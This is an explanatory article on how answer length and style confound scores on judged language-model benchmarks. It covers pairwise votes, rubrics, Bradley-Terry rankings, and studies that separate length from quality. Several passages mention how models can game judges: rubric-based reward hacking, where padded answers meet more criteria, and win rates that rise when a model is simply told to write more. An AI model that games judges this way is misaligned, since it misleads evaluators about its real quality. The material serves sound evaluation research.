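# Length and style as confounds in judged AI benchmarks

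## How open-ended answers are scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the simplest benchmarks, a program checks whether the model chose the correct option or whether its code passes a set of tests. Much of what people ask chatbots for can't be checked this way, so a judge has to read each answer and decide how good it is. The judge can be a person or another language model with grading instructions. An answer's length, layout and resemblance to a particular model's writing can change a judge's score even when its correctness stays the same. The size of this effect depends partly on what the judge has to decide and on how the benchmark turns those decisions into a number.

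### Why some tasks need a judge

MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is a set of 80 two-part questions that test how well chatbots converse and follow instructions. One asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the letter but not whether the post is engaging. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, don't help much because two good posts may share hardly any phrases. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is hard to collect enough reference answers to cover all the valid ones. In medicine too, a single reference answer is only one example of a desirable response, as *Health-SCORE* (2026) points out.

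Multiple-choice tests are easier to trust, but they miss some of what users care about. Zheng and colleagues found that people strongly preferred chat-trained models to the raw models they were built from, but scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not effectively distinguish the two.

Asking people is the most direct way to learn which answers people prefer, but it is slow and expensive, so Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge instead. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of first-turn comparisons in MT-Bench, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 itself. When the models were closely matched, GPT-4 agreed with the humans closer to 70% of the time.

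### One prompt, three scores

Suppose a user writes: "I left cooked rice on the counter overnight. Can I still eat it?" One model gives a short, correct answer: throw it away, because bacteria in cooked rice multiply at room temperature and can leave a toxin behind. Another model writes four paragraphs. They contain the same advice and the same reason, and go on to how soon to refrigerate rice and which symptoms call for a doctor. They also contain one error, a statement that thorough reheating destroys the toxin. (The toxin can survive heat that kills the bacteria.)

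In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads both answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. A judge who puts food safety first will probably pick the short answer. A judge who values the extra advice, or who misses the error, will probably pick the long one. Either way, the benchmark records one vote and not how strong the preference was. Some benchmarks do record some of this information. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, whose judge uses a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, so a strong preference affects a model's score more than a slight one.

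Comparing answers in pairs suits a large crowd of judges. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public voting site that uses pairs because it is difficult to hold many different users to one grading standard. A visitor who can't decide whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7 can still say which of two answers is better.

For an overall rating, the judge reads one answer on its own and gives it a number. In a template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates a response from 1 to 10 for "helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity", writing out its reasoning before the number. The short rice answer might get a 7 and the long one an 8, or the short one a 9 and the long one a 5, because the template doesn't specify how many points to deduct for a false statement. MT-Bench can also use overall ratings. GPT-4 rates the model's answers in both turns of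 all 80 questions out of 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 ratings.

The choice between pairs and ratings depends partly on how many judgements each requires. Twenty models make 190 possible pairs and fifty make 1,225, whereas ratings take one judgement per answer however many models there are. But Zheng and colleagues warned that ratings may miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

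A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with points attached. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion instead of forming one overall impression. The main example is HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version, OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, nearly ten per conversation.

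Some criteria carry negative points and describe things an answer should not do. In Inspect Evals' worked example, about a woman with diabetes who is afraid of starting insulin, inventing clinical information costs 8 points and an overly technical explanation costs 2. The score is

rubric score = (points of all criteria the answer meets, negative ones included) ÷ (sum of the positive points)

A rubric for the rice question might look like this:

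| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to throw the rice away | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Explains that bacteria can leave a toxin in the rice | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Explains how soon to refrigerate cooked rice | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Names symptoms that call for a doctor | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| States that reheating destroys the toxin | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Points earned | | 9 | 11 |
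| Score (15 positive points available) | | 0.60 | 0.73 |

The long answer wins despite its error. If the penalty had been 8 points, the long answer would have earned 7 and scored 0.47, and the short one would have won. Unlike the rating template, the rubric sets a definite penalty for the error, but someone still has to choose its size.

Negative points count in the numerator but not the denominator, so a score can fall below zero. An answer that only told the user to reheat the rice because heat destroys the toxin would score −4/15, or about −0.27. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the rest of the HealthBench procedure. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, never zero. The benchmark score is the plain average over conversations, so a conversation with twenty criteria counts as much as one with five. Only this average is limited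 to the range 0 to 1, so an answer's negative score still lowers it.

### From votes to a ranking

The simplest way to turn pairwise votes into a score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated opponent. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions chosen to resemble what users typed into an early chatbot demo, uses a win rate. The tested model and a fixed opponent both answer every instruction, and a model judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, written as a percentage. If they were 0.4 on the rice question and 0.8 and 0.6 on two others, the win rate over the three would be 60%.

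Dubois and colleagues list some properties that make a win rate easy to interpret. It lies between 0% and 100%, a model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. But a win rate means little unless the opponent is named, because beating a poor model 60% of the time may be less impressive than beating a strong one 45% of the time.

Arena is a voting site that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models picked by the platform answer side by side. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the original version, the visitor then chooses "A is better", "B is better", "tie" or "both are bad", and only afterwards learns which models they were. Arena has no fixed opponent, so raw win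 rates would favor models that happened to face weaker ones.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, deals with this by giving every model a single strength. The probability that model A beats model B is a logistic function of the difference between their strengths, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal strengths give a probability of one half. Suppose A beats B in three quarters of their votes, and B beats C in two thirds of theirs. The odds are then 3 to 1 and 2 to 1. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A is 1.10 above B, and B is 0.69 above C. Only differences matter, so C's strength can be set to 0, which ranks A first at 1.79 and B second at 0.69. The formula also gives an estimate for A against C, even if nobody has compared them. A should win 1 / (1 + e^−1.79), or about 86%, of the votes.

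Real votes are not this consistent. If A and C met and A won only 80%, no set of strengths would reproduce all three results exactly. The usual remedy is to find the strengths that make all the votes, taken together, most probable. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* how Arena does this with a logistic regression that has one row per vote. In each row, the model on the left gets a 1, the model on the right gets a −1, and every other model gets a 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. Arena also weights the votes, because it shows some pairs more often than others. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on closely matched models because those results were least certain.

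A single strength score per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues accept that the formula may not hold exactly, and they compute their margins of error with a method that is still valid when it doesn't.

Leaderboards usually report model strengths on the scale used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first at 1124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks tenth at 1061. That 63-point lead means winning only about 59% of votes. The second and third models are rated 1098 and 1093, with 95% confidence intervals of 1082 to 1114 and 1078 to 1108, so the votes hardly show which is better. For this reason, Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, giving the best and worst places the model could hold within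 the margins of error.

Arena-Hard combines the fixed opponent with the Bradley-Terry fit. Li and colleagues selected its 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4 Turbo to score prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed opponent, such as an early version of GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the order swapped, for a total of 1,000 judgements per model. Li and colleagues put the cost at about $20 per model.

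### Reference answers and reference models

A judge may not know whether reheating destroys the toxin. One remedy is to give it a reference answer, a text it treats as the standard of correctness. For the rice question, this could be a paragraph by a food scientist, which would contradict the error in the long answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers to each in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and added its solution to the prompt as a reference answer, the failures fell to 3.

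A reference model is a different thing. It is a model whose output serves as a standard, and it can do so in three roles:

- It can be the fixed opponent, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Its answers need not be correct, since they only set the level that other models have to beat.
- It can write the reference answers, as GPT-4 did for the mathematics questions. An error in its solution then becomes part of the standard.
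- It can write the rubric. A developer gives it the prompt and asks for criteria with points, the work that physicians did for HealthBench.

Judging answers is a separate role from writing them, but one model can do both. In the version of AlpacaEval that Dubois and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo is the fixed baseline against which other models are compared, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer.

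### Which benchmarks use people

Arena uses human judges, while the other three benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and HealthBench, use model judges. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings exclude any vote from someone who already knew which models had answered.

Arena no longer relies only on human votes. Its AutoEval replaces votes on the model under test with the output of a reward model, a model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. Arena checked AutoEval against live results using a reward model trained on data through April 2026. In June 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site opened a separate leaderboard for AI agents, which uses both votes and behaviour such as file downloads and retries. "Arena" below means the leaderboard of human votes on text answers.

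Physicians wrote HealthBench's scoring criteria, but a model applies them, and that model can differ between evaluations. Inspect Evals uses GPT-4o mini by default and asks it about each criterion separately, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* uses GPT-4. On the full set of conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 in Inspect Evals' run and 0.16 in OpenAI's paper, while GPT-4o scored 0.32 in both. Two runs are too few to attribute the gap to the judge, but HealthBench scores from different sources may not be comparable.

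## When a link between length and score is a confound

Longer answers often get higher scores, but this alone doesn't show that the scores are wrong. A long answer may deserve its score because it contains more true and useful information, but it may also get credit for words that add nothing. Telling the two apart requires an exact definition of a confound and a study designed to separate the possible causes.

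### What counts as a confound

A benchmark is meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly, such as helpfulness or medical reasoning. Social scientists call this a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the abilities of language models. A benchmark's score may also depend on things other than the construct. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on benchmarks, warns that when the link between a benchmark and its construct is weak, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading".

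A confound is a factor that moves the score but is not the quality the benchmark claims to measure. To make this exact for length, let S(q, n) be the average score a judge would give to an answer of quality q and length n. The gap between models A and B then splits into a part due to quality and a part due to length:

S(qA, nA) − S(qB, nB) = [S(qA, nA) − S(qB, nA)] + [S(qB, nA) − S(qB, nB)]

Only quality changes inside the left-hand bracket, and only length changes inside the right-hand one. Length confounds the comparison when the right-hand bracket is not zero, which requires both a judge with a length bias and models that write answers of different lengths. Suppose a judge adds 0.02 for every 1,000 characters, whatever they contain. If A's answers are 1,500 characters longer than B's, length gives A an undeserved lead of 0.03. If the two models write equally long answers, the same judge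 still ranks them correctly.

Whether a link between length and score is a confound depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how well a model serves a doctor with two minutes to spare, brevity is part of quality, and a judge is right to mark down a long answer.

Statisticians use the related word "confounder" for a variable that distorts the estimated effect of a treatment. Traditionally, any variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome qualified. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this is too loose because adjusting for such a variable can add bias instead of removing it. They propose that a confounder must precede the treatment and belong to some set of variables for which controlling for the whole set removes the bias, but controlling for only part of it does not.

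Length may not meet the requirement that a confounder come first, because it may be partly a result of quality. A model that knows more may write more because it has more to say. An analyst who subtracts everything associated with length then also subtracts some of the quality.

### Four reasons longer answers may score higher

If the long answer to the question about leftover rice outscores the short one, the reason may be that it contains more correct content. Advice on how soon to refrigerate rice is useful, and a judge who rewards it is measuring quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, and sometimes ask for detail outright, so the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero. Weakening that correlation can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward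 Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues on two methods for making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered the models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

The scoring scheme may also give longer answers more chances to earn points. If a rubric gives points for naming symptoms, an answer that lists everything the writer knows about food poisoning will probably earn them, whether or not the user needed the list.

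The judge may also favor length itself. If someone padded the short rice answer by giving the same advice three times, and its score rose, the judge would be rewarding length alone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, reports a possible sign of this. When human annotators called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

Finally, more capable models may happen to write more. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes training existing models further for medicine. After this training, one model, Apertus-70B-Instruct, gave HealthBench answers that were 1,810 characters longer on average and scored 10.0 percentage points higher. With a deduction for length, the gain was 4.6 points. Neither number isolates the model's medical ability, because the training changed both the content and length of its answers.

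A judge introduces measurement error when it rewards length itself rather than correct content. If longer answers score higher because more capable models tend to write them, the individual scores can all be right. It would then be a mistake to treat the correlation as proof of bias and lower the more capable model's score.

Extra chances to earn points are harder to classify. They could be considered an error because a rubric may credit additional material without deducting points for the time it takes to read or the mistakes it introduces. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that longer answers to the same prompt met more presence-based criteria, while length had essentially no relationship with absence-based ones. The paper notes that this is a correlation, but it is consistent with the concern that each added claim can earn points and may also be false.

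The opposing argument is that experts put those criteria in the rubric because a good answer should meet them. HealthBench Professional, a related medical benchmark from OpenAI, deducts points for length beyond 2,000 characters. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system tested on that benchmark, objects that short answers can leave out necessary content. In its sample of 525 answers, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, compared with 0.68 for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. But the length groups covered different questions, which may also have differed in difficulty.

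More data would not fully settle this disagreement, because part of it is about what the benchmark is meant to measure. The extra points do measure how much of the physicians' list an answer covers. But if the benchmark is meant to measure how well an answer serves its reader, an answer that covers the list by including everything may score too high.

### What four research designs can show

Researchers study the link between length and score in four main ways, which differ in what they hold constant. The table shows which explanations remain possible under each one if longer answers score higher.

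| Design | What stays the same | Explanations still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across models | The set of questions | Content, scoring chances, taste, ability |
| Correlation across answers to one question | The question | Content, scoring chances, taste, and ability unless the analysis accounts for the writer |
| One model told to write more or less | The question and the model | Content, scoring chances, taste |
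| One answer padded or trimmed | The question, the model and the content | Taste |

A correlation between length and score across models is the easiest kind to compute, because a leaderboard already supplies the scores and the answers, but it is also the hardest to interpret. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5, whose AlpacaEval answers average 1,471 characters, with Qwen3-235B, whose answers average 2,577. Once the analysis controlled for length, which model ranked higher depended on the judge and the control method. The models differ in many ways besides length, and comparing two averages can't show which difference matters.

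Finding no correlation across models is just as ambiguous. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 wrote answers two to four times as long as those of smaller models trained for the task, but did not score higher. The judge may have ignored length, or it may have rewarded length a little while GPT-5's content was a little worse. The study's comparisons within each model are better evidence. In these, the correlations between length and score were weak, at most 0.15, and changed sign from one model to another.

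Length and score can also be linked because some questions call for longer answers and are easier or harder to do well on. Comparing answers to the same question removes this problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, and had the same models judge all the answers. They compared answers to the same question as rated by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight and an increase of 0.59 in rubric score. Controlling for the writer accounts for a model that is better and wordier in general, but not for one that writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so there is no outside check on whether the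 longer answers were better.

The same kind of analysis can also find a negative link. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge how fairly simulated customer-service agents handled complaints. It controlled for the agent and the scenario and found that longer replies scored lower on all three aspects of fairness, most clearly on how the agent treated the customer. A long reply to an angry customer may really be worse, so this result doesn't show that the judge penalizes length itself, just as the medical result doesn't show that judges reward it.

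If people have also scored the answers, researchers can subtract the human score from the model judge's score and test whether the difference grows with length. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the writing of language learners, demonstrates this on simulated data with a built-in length effect. Length correlated 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model scores. For each standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words), the model's score rose by 0.23 points relative to the human score. The tutorial's earlier checks of agreement and reliability did not detect the effect.

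*DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests answers to questions about computer code, found a correlation of only 0.179 between answer length and the gap between model judges' scores and human judges' scores, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation in that gap. Subtracting the human scores removes the credit that both give for content, but it also hides any preference for longer answers that they share.

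### The slope of score on length

Telling one model to write more or less holds its ability constant. It also gives a simple measure, the slope of score change on length change:

slope = change in average score ÷ change in average length

With more than two length settings, researchers fit a straight line through the averages by least squares. If L and S are the average length and score at each setting, and L̄ and S̄ are their means over all the settings, then

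slope = Σ(L − L̄)(S − S̄) ÷ Σ(L − L̄)²

Suppose an invented model answers the same 100 questions under three instructions:

| Instruction | Average length (characters) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 600 | 0.42 |
| No instruction about length | 1,200 | 0.48 |
| Be detailed | 2,400 | 0.54 |

The mean length is 1,400 and the mean score is 0.48. The lengths differ from their mean by −800, −200 and 1,000, and the scores differ from theirs by −0.06, 0 and 0.06. Multiplying each length difference by its score difference and adding the results gives 48 + 0 + 60 = 108. The squared length differences add up to 1,680,000. Dividing 108 by 1,680,000 gives a slope of about 0.000064 per character, or 0.064 per 1,000 characters.

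A single slope can hide diminishing returns from length. Lengthening answers from 600 to 1,200 characters raised the score by 0.10 per 1,000 characters, while going from 1,200 to 2,400 raised it by only 0.05 per 1,000. Applying the overall slope of 0.064 to a model that already writes long answers would overstate what it gains from writing more.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses this design on a medical benchmark scored with rubrics. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, each answered 406 questions three times, once when asked for a concise interpretation, once for an interpretation, and once for a detailed interpretation. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,520. The slopes for the two models on two types of question ranged from 0.042 to 0.079 per 1,000 characters,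 with an average of 0.058.

The average effect of length on score is large compared with the gaps between some models. On the benchmark's standardized cases, the models in second and fourth place scored 0.453 and 0.442, a difference that about 190 characters would account for at the average slope. But the paper warns that the slope combines two effects, because a request for detail changes what a model includes as well as how much it writes. Two models could have the same slope for different reasons, one because it adds useful findings and the other because it adds filler.

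### Changing length while keeping the content

Padding or trimming an answer comes closest to isolating a judge's preference for length. In the invented example, suppose someone padded the 1,200-character answers to 2,400 characters without adding any information, and the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.49. That is a gain of about 0.008 per 1,000 characters, compared with 0.05 per 1,000 over the same range when the model was free to add content. The preference for length would explain about a sixth of the original gain, and new content or extra chances to score would explain the rest.

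Measuring the effect of length on an answer's score is difficult because nothing else about the answer should change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reward models. The naive method sorts existing answers into long and short ones and compares their average scores, which mixes the effect of length with all the other differences between the two groups. A better method has a language model rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter, then compares the scores of the rewrite and the original. But the model also makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

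Reber and colleagues used film reviews to show how much this can matter. They inserted typing errors only into reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much an opening vowel changed a reward model's score. The true effect was close to zero. Comparing each review with a single rewrite made opening vowels appear to lower the score, because the rewriting had also removed the errors.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. A long answer becomes a short one, and the short one then becomes a long one again. The comparison is between the two rewrites, and the original drops out. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the correction cancels. For answers that start out long, the estimate is

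effect of length = average of [score of the long second rewrite − score of the short first rewrite]

For answers that start out short, the method reverses the order, then combines the two groups in a weighted average. In the film-review test, its estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than in the naive comparison. They concluded that much of the reported length bias in reward models may come from naive evaluation.

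The method assumes that the rewriter's unintended changes are the same in both directions, and that their effect on the score adds to that of the intended change. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add new facts, and one asked to shorten it may drop some. If those facts raise the reward model's score, the method would overestimate the effect of length, so this problem is unlikely to explain the small estimates. The experiments covered reward models from 2024 and earlier, and a chatbot following grading instructions could behave differently.

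### An exam-grading study in which the link disappears

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found that length and score were strongly related within questions but not between writers. The study used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from three Taiwanese national examinations. Ten called for short answers, ten for essays or worked solutions, and four for drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the questions and rubrics from the published exam files. Lin counts any official answer as part of the rubric.

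Two less expensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, producing six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six configurations then judged all eight sheets three times, giving 8 × 6 × 3 × 24 = 3,456 verdicts. The empty sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks. Differences between the models' answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between judges 0.2%.

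Length alone does not explain the judges' scores, although the correlation between the two, taken alone, would suggest a strong length bias. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as long as Luna's 230, and scored almost the same, 0.875 against 0.868. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538. Luna's average score rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length.

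This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association reverses or disappears when an analyst groups the data differently. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) gives the example of a drug that appears to help patients overall but is harmful within each age group. That can happen if most of the people who take the drug are in an age group that recovers more easily anyway.

An invented exam question shows how the paradox can arise with length. A terse writer and a wordy writer each produce three answers, and each cell gives the length in characters and the score:

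| Writer | Thin answer | Fuller answer | Complete answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 100; 0.7 | 200; 0.9 | 390; 1.0 | 230; 0.87 |
| Wordy | 300; 0.7 | 450; 0.8 | 810; 1.0 | 520; 0.83 |

Each writer's answers get longer and better as they cover more of the question. Across all six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is +0.62. Yet the wordy writer, who uses more characters to cover the same content, has the lower average score. Length correlates with score within the question because longer answers are more complete, but the difference in length between the writers mostly reflects wordiness.

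Lin explains the real results the same way, saying that the judges gave credit for the criteria an answer covered and that more complete answers tended to be longer. The results show that even a high correlation within questions doesn't prove length bias, but they are weaker evidence that the judges had no such bias. The comparison between Luna and Sonnet is a correlation across only two models, so Sonnet's content may have been slightly worse, with the judges' slight preference for length making up the difference. Lin did not test this directly by padding or trimming answers.

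Lin also used twelve of the questions to test which part of the rubric kept the judges consistent. Lin measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that reflects differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges. It was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 after Lin removed the criteria and scoring levels but kept the official answers. When Lin removed the official answers as well, it fell to 0.628, and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. On a mathematics question and a civics question, which the judges could work out unaided, the scores still separated the writers as well as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers' scores shrank to about a third. Three of the twelve questions, all writing tasks, had no published official answer.

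The main length comparison used the full rubrics, so it may not carry over to benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, whose judge has neither a rubric nor an official answer. The study also used only 24 questions, all graded in Traditional Chinese. It had one model from each family, so it can't separate a family's style from that model's other traits. No human marked the answers, so the judges' agreement with one another doesn't show that an examiner would agree with them. The lack of human marks is a particular problem for the writing tasks. The six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another under every version of the rubric, and Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to tell them apart.

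### When a method and its measure both depend on length

Length can also distort a comparison of methods that score answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. A good method gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than correct ones. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. A method no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

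Computing AUROC requires knowing which answers are correct. Researchers usually leave that to an automatic measure that compares each answer with a reference answer, and the measure makes mistakes. Let r be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and w the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty method, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

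measured AUROC − 0.5 = (r + w − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If r and w are both 0.9, two methods with true values of 0.80 and 0.70 get measured values of 0.74 and 0.66. Both measured values are too low, but the better method still scores higher. As long as r + w is greater than 1, random mistakes shrink every method's lead over chance by the same factor and, given enough data, don't change the ranking.

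This protection fails when the mistakes depend on something the uncertainty method also uses. Suppose the measure tends to mark long correct answers as wrong, and one of the methods assigns more uncertainty to longer answers. That method gets credit for doubting correct answers, while a method that ignores length does not. Santilli and colleagues call this mutual bias. It can rank the worse method first, and collecting more answers doesn't help, because the mistakes all skew the comparison in the same direction.

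This pattern appeared in tests of eight uncertainty methods on four models and four sets of questions. One common method multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer. Each probability is below 1, so a longer answer tends to get a smaller product and therefore a higher uncertainty. ROUGE-L, a common measure of correctness based on word overlap, tends to favor short answers. Under measures like ROUGE-L, counting an answer's characters did about as well as some real uncertainty methods, but it came last when model judges decided which answers were correct.

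The researchers also had four people check each of 450 answers. The model judges agreed most with these people and depended least on length. But the judges had reference answers, and the models under test were told to answer in one brief sentence, so the results are weak evidence about judging four-paragraph answers without a reference.

The same reasoning applies to a judged benchmark that compares training methods. Random errors by the judge make the methods look more alike. But if the judge favors longer answers, methods that produce them gain an advantage, and the ranking partly reflects how much each method lengthens answers.

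## Whether judges prefer long or short answers

Many model judges favor longer answers, some show no clear preference, and several recent reward models give correct answers lower scores for being long. A judge's preference can change with its instructions and with the kind of text that makes an answer longer, because judges respond differently to new information, elaboration and repetition.

### The padded-list test and later comparisons with people

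Zheng and colleagues published an early test of length bias in their 2023 MT-Bench paper. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2. As *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes, rewording can also change an answer's fluency and style, so padding tests share the problem of unintended changes that Reber and colleagues studied.

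Part of the preference for length probably comes from training data. Developers train reward models on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Singhal and colleagues showing that longer answers are over-represented among those marked better. A reward model can therefore learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Chatbots may learn to do the same, since developers often use reward models to train them.

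If people favor longer answers, a model judge that agrees with them will too, so *PRIMEAPE* measured how much more each model judge favored longer answers than human annotators did. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points for Llama-3.3-70B, while Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored longer answers about 2 points less than the annotators did. The average difference over all judges was +4.7 points, or +6.5 without three judges with low validity. The preference also varied by language. When the annotators called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 53.6% of the time in Yoruba and 79.4% of the time in Spanish.

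### Desirability and information mass

Judges may favor longer answers because those answers contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested this explanation by splitting an answer's quality, as the judge perceives it, into two parts. Desirability is the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abusive language, and not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues assume that the judge adds them together:

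perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

A model wins a comparison when the judge perceives its answer as higher quality. In the leftover rice example, the advice about refrigeration gives the long answer more information mass, but the false statement about reheating makes it less desirable. The judge's choice depends on whether the gain in information mass is larger than the loss in desirability.

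Hu and colleagues measured information mass with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much an answer contains that a reader could not predict from the prompt alone. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length but leaves its information mass unchanged.

The main experiments used AlpacaEval's instructions. The same version of GPT-4 wrote the test answers, wrote the fixed baseline answers and judged between them, so its ordinary answers had a win rate of 50%. To test desirability, the researchers changed the answers while keeping the entropy roughly constant. Answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical or toxic won far less than 50% of the time, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated details. Ordinary answers repeated three times also fell below 50%. Asking GPT-4 for logical answers raised the win rate.

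In a test of information mass, GPT-4 was asked for a concise answer with only the most crucial points, a detailed answer covering all relevant aspects, or an ordinary answer with no instruction about length. The detailed answers won most often, followed by the ordinary ones and then the concise ones. Entropy was also highest for the detailed answers and lowest for the concise ones.

Hu and colleagues then wrote a single prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%, and GPT-3.5's win rate against the same opponent from 15.5% to 29.9%. Because the prompt also asked for relevance and logic, these gains can't all be put down to length. But the concise and detailed answers show that AlpacaEval's raw win rate was "length gameable", the term Dubois and colleagues use for a measure that changes significantly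 when a model is simply asked to write more or less.

Whether this is a bias or a reasonable preference for information depends on how useful the extra information is. The tripled answers lost despite being longer, which is good evidence that GPT-4 was not rewarding length itself. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful or true. The instruction to be detailed called for relevant material, which a user may well have wanted. But Hu and colleagues describe one case, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, in which GPT-4 preferred an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning and people preferred a much shorter one.

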